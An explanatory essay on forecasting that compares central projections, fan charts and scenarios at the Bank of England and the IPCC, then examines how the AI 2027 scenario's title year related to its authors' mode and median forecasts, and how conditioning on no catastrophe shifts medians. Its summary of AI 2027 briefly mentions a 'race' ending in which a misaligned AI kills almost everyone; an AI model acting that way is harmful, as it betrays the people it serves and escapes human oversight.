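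- In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment, because it assumed that the government's job-support scheme would end. Most people expected the scheme to continue, but the government had not yet announced an extension.
- In August 2022 it projected high inflation and a long recession, on the assumption that the government would not help households with energy bills. Again, most people expected help.
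- In November 2022 it projected a long recession, largely because market prices implied higher interest rates than the committee probably expected.

The Bank published the "most likely" outcome under assumptions that its committee sometimes thought unlikely. Readers could see the assumptions but could not work out what the committee expected, because it did not publish its own forecast of interest rates or government policy. The assumed market rates were also inconsistent with the rest of the forecast, which was a mode. Leaving aside risk premiums, market rates reflect the average of the rates that investors think possible.

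Bernanke advised the Bank to keep the central forecast but give it less prominence, and to publish selected scenarios beside it. The scenarios could compare different interest rate policies, show what would happen if a particular risk came about, or test what the Bank's policy would do if the committee had misunderstood the economy. He also advised the Bank to report its past errors and describe the present risks in words. In *Improving Fed communications* (2025), he similarly proposed that the Fed publish a staff forecast alongside alternative scenarios.

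In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank. Many supported more use of scenarios but did not want to lose the probabilities. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing a few is surely even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart. Kate Barker, also a former member, thought scenarios were less suited to showing uncertainty about how a known shock would spread through the economy. David Aikman asked how anyone would hold the Bank to account. Over many years, people can check whether inflation falls inside the 90% band about 90% of the time, but it is unclear how they would do the same for a set of scenarios.

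In one such check, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell in the bands about as often as they should. The charts for growth were less well calibrated. A statistical method that estimates the distribution from current economic conditions did better than the fan charts in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. *Unknown measures* (2023), a post on the Bank staff's blog, Bank Underground, presents a similar model for inflation. In that model, high inflation expectations increase the risk of very high inflation, and spare capacity in the economy increases the risk of very low inflation.

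These models base the width and skew on past data, which Bernanke complained the Bank's fan charts did not do, though they can capture only risks that have appeared in that data. His case is therefore stronger against the way the Bank made its fan charts than against publishing probabilities at all.

### What the Bank has done since the review

In its reply to Bernanke, the Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not worked well with the public, but left open whether scenarios could replace them. In the speech *What if things are different*, Lombardelli (2025) discussed how scenarios could help the committee think about an economy that departed from its baseline.

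The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (February 2026) described its central projection as a reasonable baseline for how most of the committee thought the economy would develop if neither of two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialised to a meaningful degree. This is close to Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection, with the two risks as the excluded surprises. Scenarios in the same report explored other courses the economy might take, but readers could not combine them with the central projection into an overall forecast without knowing how likely the committee thought those surprises were.

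Two months later, war in the Middle East had made energy prices so uncertain that the Bank dropped the central projection. The *Monetary Policy Report* for April 2026 has three scenarios, and the committee voted 8–1 to keep interest rates at 3.75%. In the mildest, Scenario A, oil and gas prices follow the path implied by futures markets, and households cut spending by more than past experience suggests (Reuters, 2026). The energy shock is short and demand is weak, so higher energy prices do not set off further rises in wages and prices. Inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 and then falls to slightly below 2%.

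In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) compares the three scenarios of April 2026 with May 2020, the only other time in recent memory that the Bank had published no central forecast. Early in the pandemic, the Bank replaced its usual projection with one "illustrative scenario", which was still the committee's best guess. None of the three scenarios in April 2026 was a best guess, and the Bank neither gave their probabilities nor said which came closest to what the committee expected.

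Taylor argues that scenarios cannot provide a baseline probability distribution or replace a coherent view of the most likely path. He also defends the fan chart, arguing that its reputation suffered mainly because the Bank sometimes got the central path and the skew wrong, and mixed past errors with ad hoc judgement.

He gives an example of how a false assumption can spoil a central path. Investors want extra return for the risk of holding long-term debt, which makes market interest rates higher than the rates they expect. The Bank took market rates at face value in its 2024–26 forecasts, so it assumed tighter policy than investors expected. Rates that high should have pushed inflation below the 2% target after two or three years. The Bank still forecast inflation near 2%, which implied a series of boosts to demand that never came. From February 2025 to February 2026, its forecasts kept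 missing in the same direction, and it repeatedly revised its inflation forecast down and its estimate of spare capacity up.

The same speech also contains good evidence for conditional paths. In January 2026 the Bank examined its largest recent inflation error, for late 2022, by rerunning its August 2021 models with the energy prices and other conditions that later occurred. Changed energy prices and other global factors explained much of the error. Because the Bank had recorded its assumptions, it could separate those that turned out wrong from mistakes in its models, which it could not have done with only a distribution for inflation.

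The central projection returned in the *Monetary Policy Report* for July 2026. The committee judged that the risks to inflation were "tilted to the upside" relative to it. That phrase gives the direction of the skew but not its size. It would describe an 80% chance of inflation above the mode as well as it describes the 59% chance in the worked example above.

### Should emissions scenarios have probabilities?

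Climate scientists have argued over the same choice. How much the world warms depends partly on physics and partly on future emissions, which are shaped by population, technology, economic growth and politics. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios in four families, each with its own story about how the world would develop. The IPCC called the scenarios equally sound and gave none of them a probability. A year later, it used them with climate models to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

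In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios published without probabilities. A government deciding how high to build its sea walls needs to know whether 5.8°C of warming has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance. Schneider argued that if the experts who built the scenarios did not estimate the probabilities, people who knew less about the subject would.

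In 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper assigned probabilities to the IPCC's emissions scenarios in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They treated the scenarios as equally likely, combined them with uncertainty about the climate and arrived at a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C. But the IPCC had called the scenarios "equally sound", which does not mean equally likely, and equal weights depend on how the scenarios are grouped. One of the four families, A1, had 17 of the 40 scenarios, though not because the IPCC thought it more likely. A1 gets a 42.5% chance if the scenarios are weighted equally, but 25% if the families are.

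Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a physical event from repeated observations, but the twenty-first century will happen only once, and its emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made. Probabilities from an expert panel would obscure this ignorance, and policymakers might then stop preparing for futures that the experts considered unlikely.

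The argument about choices is the stronger of the two, because a government deciding whether to cut emissions gains little from being told that it will probably cut them. But this is a reason to give separate probabilities for the outcomes under each policy, and much of the remaining uncertainty, such as the future cost of solar power, is outside any one government's control. The argument about repetition would also rule out probabilities for elections, since nobody can repeat next year's election either. Yet people bet on elections, and their stated probabilities can be compared with results over many different events.

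Past energy projections had been consistently overconfident. In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines without probabilities would make this overconfidence worse. A detailed story seems more likely than it is, and it makes other routes to the same result harder to imagine. High emissions, for instance, could come from rapid growth in rich countries, cheap coal in poor ones or the failure of a promising technology. An analyst with a vivid story about one of these may overlook the others. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to give probabilities with their projections and to design them for the needs of particular decision-makers.

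The IPCC has since combined scenarios with probabilities. The first part of its sixth assessment report, published in 2021, uses five main emissions scenarios and gives probabilities for the warming that would follow, but not for the scenarios themselves. With intermediate emissions, its best estimate for 2081–2100 is 2.7°C above the 1850–1900 level, and its "very likely" range (at least a 90% chance) is 2.1–3.5°C. With very high emissions, the best estimate is 4.4°C and the very likely range is 3.3–5.7°C. The IPCC now also makes some judgements about the scenarios, noting that recent developments in energy have made the very high path less likely.

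This mixture of scenarios and ranges leaves out less than the scenarios of 2000 did. Readers who have a view about future emissions can weight the scenarios accordingly and combine them with the IPCC's ranges to estimate how likely 4°C of warming is, but other readers still can't.

### What detailed stories do to judged probability

Morgan and Keith's warning rests on psychology experiments. The details that make a story less likely can also make it easier to believe.

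Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, and then to predict the result. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, even though the exercise gave neither group any new information about the election.

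At a forecasting congress in July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. They reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

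The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of themselves. Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted himself or herself. The experiment is therefore a fair model of how people usually encounter a scenario, without a shorter version to compare it with.

Reading several scenarios does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting political experts' predictions, describes scenario exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan. He asked experts to divide the future into mutually exclusive outcomes that covered every possibility, and to work through scenarios leading to each one. Each outcome began to seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was largest among open-minded experts who considered many points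 of view, the group that had made better predictions elsewhere in his research.

Scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100% does not undo the effect of reading scenarios. Suppose an expert starts with 50%, 30% and 20% for three outcomes, and after reading a scenario for each gives them 60%, 50% and 40%. These add up to 150%, so dividing each by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The least likely outcome still rises from 20% to 27%. The expert may have learned something from the scenarios that justifies the change, but the same change would happen if the scenarios had only been vivid.

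Later work supports Carroll's finding but qualifies it. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter asked some householders to imagine themselves using cable television and gave others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. But Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that imagining an illness made it seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when they were vague and hard to picture.

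A scenario can distort readers' judgement of probability in either direction. A detailed account of a familiar danger may make it look too likely, while an unfamiliar danger may look less likely after readers have struggled to picture it. A forecaster can limit the first effect by asking readers for the probability of the outcome before showing them the scenario, and by asking them afterwards how else the outcome could come about.

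## How did the most likely year in AI 2027 relate to its authors' distributions?

When the scenario *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but that AGI would probably arrive later. These views were consistent because 2027 was the mode of their forecasts and their medians were later. In the nineteen months after publication, the medians moved further from 2027 and then came back to it.

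### What the scenario depicts and how the team wrote it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, which starts an *intelligence explosion*, in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. According to Scott Alexander's launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American system, and the two countries race each other.

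The story splits into two endings when a committee of officials and executives decides whether to slow down after warnings that the AI is misaligned. In the "race" ending, they carry on, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, they take a few extra months, switch to a safer design and build AI that does what they want.

AI 2027 was the long-promised sequel to a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Kokotajlo published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Alexander thinks a reader who didn't know the date of the 2021 forecast could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Its mistakes included a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

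The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. When rewriting, they could change an early step after seeing where it led, so the result may not be the stepwise path they would have produced in a single pass.

The AI Futures Project called the *AI 2027* scenario its best guess and said that its goal was predictive accuracy, but also that the scenario depicted one of many possible futures. When Kokotajlo posted it on a forum, he wrote that the team was "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". In his AXRP interview, released in August 2026, Lifland says the story was meant to be as plausible as possible for something with that much detail. Vague stories are more likely to be true, he says, but specific ones give people something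 to disagree with. He now thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprising events, although critics could have objected to each one.

AI 2027 has two endings partly to show uncertainty. Lifland recalls that the team worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They thought the race ending was more likely, and wrote the other to show what success might look like. They also tried for some time to write a success story that didn't depend on solving the alignment problem in two or three months, but could not make the politics realistic.

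### Why the team kept 2027

When work on the first draft began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, the year in the title. In February 2025, when the scenario was almost finished, he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing from benchmark trends and the gaps between benchmarks and real work.

Alexander says the team kept the dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and changing it would have been "annoying". Lifland similarly tells AXRP that the team could adjust the figures for computing power fairly easily, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have meant rewriting a large part of the story.

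Alexander acknowledged the gap in his launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He says that the other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things had roughly a one-in-five chance of going at least that fast.

The gap was large for Lifland, whose median for AGI was 2031. Two versions of the team's timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for full automation of coding, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being mistaken or missing something. He then added a year to get from coding to AGI.

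The forecast peaked early because it combined a cluster of early dates with a wide spread of later ones, which made the distribution right-skewed. The model extended a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Lifland put 45% on the trend staying exponential, with each doubling needing the same increase in inputs, 45% on each doubling needing a smaller increase than the last, and 10% on a slower trend. Coding could be fully automated by 2026 or early 2027 if the doublings speed up strongly and soon, but otherwise it could take much longer.

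An early date also made the rest of the story faster. Lifland thinks that if coding automation arrives soon, it is a sign that each increase in computing power and each better algorithm produces a lot of progress, so the next milestones should follow sooner too. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* starts by assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario. It gives a 15% chance that such a system could already do the work of the best human AI researcher. Otherwise, its median is that people working without AI would need four more years to get there, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. But the forecast also has superhuman coders speeding up algorithmic progress fivefold, which would cut four years of work to less than ten months. The later dates in the story are therefore forecasts of what would follow an early start, and someone who expects a late start can't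 simply shift them all by the same number of years.

### The same forecasters, several milestones

Reports of the team's forecasts often compare a year for one milestone with a year for another. The main milestones are:

- a *superhuman coder*, which does the job of the best human coder in AI research, only faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies
- an *automated coder*, a slightly weaker milestone, which an AI company would value so much that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work
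- a *superhuman AI researcher*, good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI
- *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually everything, and which the team treats as AGI

The table uses the AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts up to January 2026 and Ord's description of Kokotajlo's distribution that month. It also uses two of the group's later posts, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

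| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Kokotajlo | AGI | median 2027 |
| January 2024 | Lifland | AGI | median 2038 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | mode 2027, median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | median 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | median 2031 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | median about 2030 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | median 2035 |
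| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | mode 2028, median December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | median January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

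Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year moved by one year, while his median moved by two or more. The mode depends only on where the peak is, but the median also depends on how much probability is in the tail.

Ord's figures for the January 2026 distribution imply that the most likely year, 2028, had only about a one-in-seven chance, while dates after 2050, or never, had more than one in ten. The estimate for 2028 assumes that the 27% chance of arrival by 2028 runs to the end of that year, and that at least 10% had built up by the end of 2027, the year in which the 80% interval starts. On those assumptions, 2028 had at most 17%. The total reaches 50% by December 2030, so 2029 and 2030 together had about 23%. Neither could have more than the most likely year, so 2028 had at least 11.5%.

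### What the newspapers compared

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo had already written in November that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the team's timelines, which were longer than 2027 from the start, were now a bit longer still.

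In January 2026 the Guardian ran a headline about a leading AI expert delaying his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar stories. The Romanian news channel Antena 3 retold the Guardian's account in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The article gives 2027 as the earlier date for fully autonomous coding, the early 2030s as the new one, and 2034 for superintelligence. Although it mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" date and that some members of the team had later dates in mind, a reader could easily conclude that the forecast had moved by seven years.

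In a correction that month, the AI Futures Project objected that the stories made its authors sound certain of 2027 and compared an old mode with later medians. It also pointed out two less obvious errors. The new model's website displayed results for Lifland's assumptions by default, and several newspapers attributed them to Kokotajlo, whose dates were earlier. Some of the dates treated as medians also came from running the model once with every input set to its median. This can give a different answer from the median of many simulations, just as adding the medians of the steps in the five-step project did not give the project's median.

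The team admitted that it had contributed to the confusion by not reporting its new mode or its old medians very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare the old and new modes, or the old and new medians, would have had to search for the figures. The team also wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article was wrong.

The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but they were wrong about how far because they compared different statistics and sometimes different milestones.

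### Did publishing the mode mislead people?

Under the heading "Mode ≠ Median", the AI alignment researcher Max Harms forecast a backlash against the scenario. A forum commenter called the choice of 2027 disingenuous.

Lifland answers such criticism by saying that the scenario was faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, another reader objected that "mode" might instead mean the date reached by adding up the likeliest steps, which tends to be too early. Lifland replied that he had meant only the most likely year for AGI. Someone could believe 2027 was the most likely year without having reached that date step by step.

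The charge of disingenuousness seems too strong. Alexander published the gap between mode and median on the day the scenario came out, and admitted that changing the date was too much work. But most people who heard of AI 2027 probably saw the title before the launch post, if they saw the post at all. The scenario's page called it a best guess, and the team did not add a note there until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The note explained that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the team's medians were somewhat later. Some readers were bound to take a title with a year in it as a prediction for that year, and one sentence near the top could have given them the median.

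Starting the story later would have required rewriting it, and no single date could have matched every author's median because their medians differed. Setting it in 2031, for example, would have matched Lifland's median but been several years later than Kokotajlo's. The team could have kept 2027 and printed each author's median and 80% interval beside it.

### The return to 2027

The medians began moving earlier again before most of the criticism had died down. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and more confidence in their methods. They had become dissatisfied with forecasting from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, because nobody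 knew what length would correspond to full automation, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would keep accelerating. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their software engineers, and preferred the second.

The large change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Lifland as saying that his median for this milestone had been about 2030 before the update. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had reached 50% probability only at the end of 2028.

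Their main evidence was a report by METR on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They note that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

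The figure surprised them. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They could say how surprising it was because they had published a distribution. From the original scenario alone, they could have said only whether events were ahead of or behind one path.

They then tried several ways of extending the new evidence:

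| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Continuing the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the growth in how much AI staff say it speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Continuing the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the growth in how much extra speed each point on a general index of AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
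| Keeping only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | Median February 2027 |

The last method uses conditional probability, as in the worked example at the start, with the speed-up from AI as the condition. The team keeps only the simulated futures in which that speed-up is about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looks at the dates in those futures. The date moves later when they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the futures that match both figures tend to have slower growth than those that match the November figure alone.

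Most of these results agree on 2027, but they are not five independent confirmations. Several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so an error there would affect them together. The filtered model also relies on futures to which it gave very low probabilities, and the team has not worked out why those probabilities were so low. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, the remaining simulations may have the right speed-up for the wrong reasons and give the wrong dates. The authors say they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledge that they may have made modelling errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. They also warn that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and that assuming an exponential trend may be too cautious.

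Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that much of the evidence had been available for months, so part of the sudden shift was people catching up with it. He adds that when growth is exponential, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

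Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the measurements. Using figures published by the companies, and adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that AI inside OpenAI has an 80% success rate on real research tasks that would take a person only about 16 minutes. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. The task lengths in the original scenario are more than a hundred times as long, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the scenario. Naam acknowledges that the team had expected a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones.

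This is strong evidence against reading the scenario's task lengths as a description of everyday work. It is weaker evidence about METR's estimate, which concerns how fast a company's research is moving overall. AI could speed up research considerably even if people had to check and restart it every few minutes. Naam's other two objections are more relevant to the update. First, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public report, so outsiders cannot check it. Second, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. If AI's share were half of what METR guessed, the speed-up would be nearer 1.35 times than 1.7.

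The title AI 2027 refers to the year its authors considered most likely for AGI in April 2025, though they thought AGI had a less than even chance of arriving by the end of that year. Their forecast for 2027 as of November 2026 is about an earlier milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which they consider likely that year. Their chances of TED-AI arriving by the end of 2027 range from 35% to 65%, so at least one of them still has a median later than 2027.

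The backlash that Harms forecast may still come if 2027 passes quietly. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz tells readers to prepare for both dramatic changes in 2027 and a fairly normal 2029. He expects some critics to treat a quiet 2027 as proof that the forecasters were never worth listening to. He thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility for a quiet 2027, but only as much as being wrong about something they considered uncertain warrants.

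### What grading the scenario can show

AI 2027 was specific enough for the team to check its early predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated the pace of progress on each figure relative to the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65%, and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. In July they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%.

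Lifland and Kokotajlo's result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse guide.

They used the pace to make a new forecast. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to about 33 months after publication. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At the July pace of 75%, the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a slower pace than this before counting AI's own contribution to research, because computing power and staff numbers could not keep growing so quickly.

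Whether a pace of 65% counts as a failed prediction depends on what the authors expected. AI 2027 has AI passing human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. If Kokotajlo's median of 2028 means the middle of that year, he expected this to take 39 months, which is about 69% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of mid-2031 meant 75 months, or 36%. On this rough comparison, progress in 2025 was close to what Kokotajlo expected and considerably faster than Lifland expected, though well behind the scenario they wrote together.

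The comparison assumes a steady pace, but the scenario depends on progress speeding up. An average over benchmark scores, data centres and revenue can therefore miss what matters most to the date. In the team's own grading, AI's speed-up of research was 17% of what the scenario had predicted, compared with 65% overall. If METR is right, however, that speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario by November.

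## What does "conditional on no catastrophe" mean, and which way does it move the date?

In the race ending of AI 2027, the catastrophe comes after the AI. But a nuclear war or a pandemic could come first and stop anyone from building the AI. Forecasters often exclude that possibility by giving their dates "conditional on no catastrophe". Readers can interpret this phrase in several ways, and the same beliefs can put the median date 29 or 50 years away depending on the interpretation.

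Suppose a forecaster has beliefs about two dates. *A* is when the event would happen if no catastrophe got in its way, and *C* is when the catastrophe would happen if the event did not get in its way. Whichever comes first prevents the other, so each is a *competing risk* for the other. The forecaster could then publish any of three forecasts:

- The *unconditional forecast* is the chance that the event happens by a date, counting the futures in which the catastrophe prevents it.
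- The *conditioned forecast* is the distribution of dates among only those futures in which no catastrophe comes first.
- The *catastrophe-removed forecast* is the distribution of dates the forecaster would expect if the catastrophe could not happen at all.

The first worked example gave an unconditional and a conditioned forecast for the machine. It gave no catastrophe-removed forecast, because that requires an extra belief about when the machine would have gone on sale in the futures that the catastrophe cut short, and the example didn't include one.

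Suppose *A* and *C* are independent, and let *f*(*t*) be the probability density of *A* and *S*(*t*) the probability that *C* is later than *t*. The event happens at time *t* only if *A* equals *t* and no catastrophe has come by then, so the density of that outcome is *f*(*t*) × *S*(*t*). Integrating this density up to a given date gives the unconditional forecast. Dividing the result by the integral over all dates, which is the probability that the event comes first, gives the conditioned forecast. The catastrophe-removed forecast uses *f*(*t*) alone.

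*S*(*t*) can only fall over time, so conditioning keeps a smaller share of the late dates than of the early ones. If the dates are independent, the catastrophe-removed median is therefore no earlier than the conditioned median and no later than the unconditional median.

### Alice's three medians

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, wrote *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018) to make readers cringe when someone asks for a median AGI date conditional on civilisation not collapsing first. He imagines a forecaster, Alice, who thinks that, ignoring other dangers, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She also thinks that without AGI, a nuclear war would cause human extinction within the same 100 years, with every date equally likely. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

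If the war could not happen, Alice's median for AGI would be 50 years. Conditioning on no war coming first gives a much earlier date, because the war is less likely to come first if AGI arrives early. The chance of no war before AGI is 90% if AGI would arrive in year 10, but only 10% if it would arrive in year 90.

The chance that AGI arrives by year *t* with no war before it is *t*/100 − *t*²/20,000. This peaks at 50% in year 100, because the war comes first in half of all futures, so Alice's unconditional median is 100 years. Dividing by 50% gives the conditional chance, 1 − (1 − *t*/100)². This equals 50% when 1 − *t*/100 = √0.5 ≈ 0.707, so the conditional median is 29.3 years.

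Garrabrant gives this median as 33 years, but that is the mean. The conditioned density falls in a straight line from 2% a year at the start to zero in year 100, so its mean is a third of the way along, at 33.3 years. The chance that AGI has arrived by then is 56%. The error doesn't affect his argument, and the correct median is even further from 50.

Garrabrant thinks that most people who hear the question imagine a world where catastrophes magically cannot happen. He thinks this version is more useful to discuss, because two people who disagree about AGI can find the source of their disagreement without also settling their views on nuclear war. But he complains that the question literally asks for something else, and that some people answer it literally. A commenter on the post similarly argues that some respondents would leave out nuclear war because it never occurred to them, while more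 pedantic ones would adjust for it. If half of a group of Alices answered 50 and the other half 29.3, they would seem to disagree about AGI when they had only read the question differently.

### A more dangerous world gives an earlier date

Alice is an extreme case because she is certain that one of the two events will happen within a century. Suppose instead that, as long as neither has happened, the event has a constant rate of 2% a year and the catastrophe a constant rate of 1% a year. With the catastrophe removed, the median time to the event is ln 2 / 0.02, or 34.7 years.

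The conditioned forecast has a density proportional to e^(−0.02*t*) × e^(−0.01*t*), or e^(−0.03*t*). An event with a 3% yearly rate has the same curve, so the median is ln 2 / 0.03, or 23.1 years. The unconditional chance by year *t* is ⅔ × (1 − e^(−0.03*t*)), because the event comes before a catastrophe two times in three. This chance reaches 50% after 46.2 years.

The 3% is the combined rate of the event and the catastrophe. When their rates stay in a fixed proportion, as they do here and in Alice's case, the conditioned date of the event has the same distribution as the date of whichever comes first. The conditioned median of 23.1 years is therefore also the median time until one of them happens, and a higher rate of catastrophe would shorten it.

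The table keeps the event's rate at 2% and changes only the danger.

| Yearly rate of catastrophe | Chance the event ever happens | Catastrophe-removed median | Conditioned median | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 34.7 years | 33.0 years | 35.4 years |
| 1% | 67% | 34.7 years | 23.1 years | 46.2 years |
| 2% | 50% | 34.7 years | 17.3 years | none |
| 8% | 20% | 34.7 years | 6.9 years | none |

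In the last row, a reader who sees only the conditioned forecast would expect the event in about seven years, though the forecaster thinks it will probably never happen. In that scenario, the event has to happen early if it happens at all. In the first row, the three medians are within two and a half years of each other, so the choice between them hardly matters.

### How to redraw a future

To get from Alice's actual beliefs to the answer he wanted, Garrabrant proposes a procedure:

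1. Draw a future at random, with each future as likely as the forecaster believes it to be.
2. If AGI comes first, record its date and stop.
3. If a catastrophe comes first, note its date and draw another future from among those in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by then.
4. Repeat until a future ends with AGI.

Suppose Alice draws a future with a nuclear war in year 40. Ordinary conditioning discards it and starts again from today, so the next draw might have AGI in year 10. Under Garrabrant's procedure, the next draw starts from year 40, and AGI arrives between years 40 and 100. Ordinary conditioning makes AGI look earlier because it discards the 40 years without AGI along with the war.

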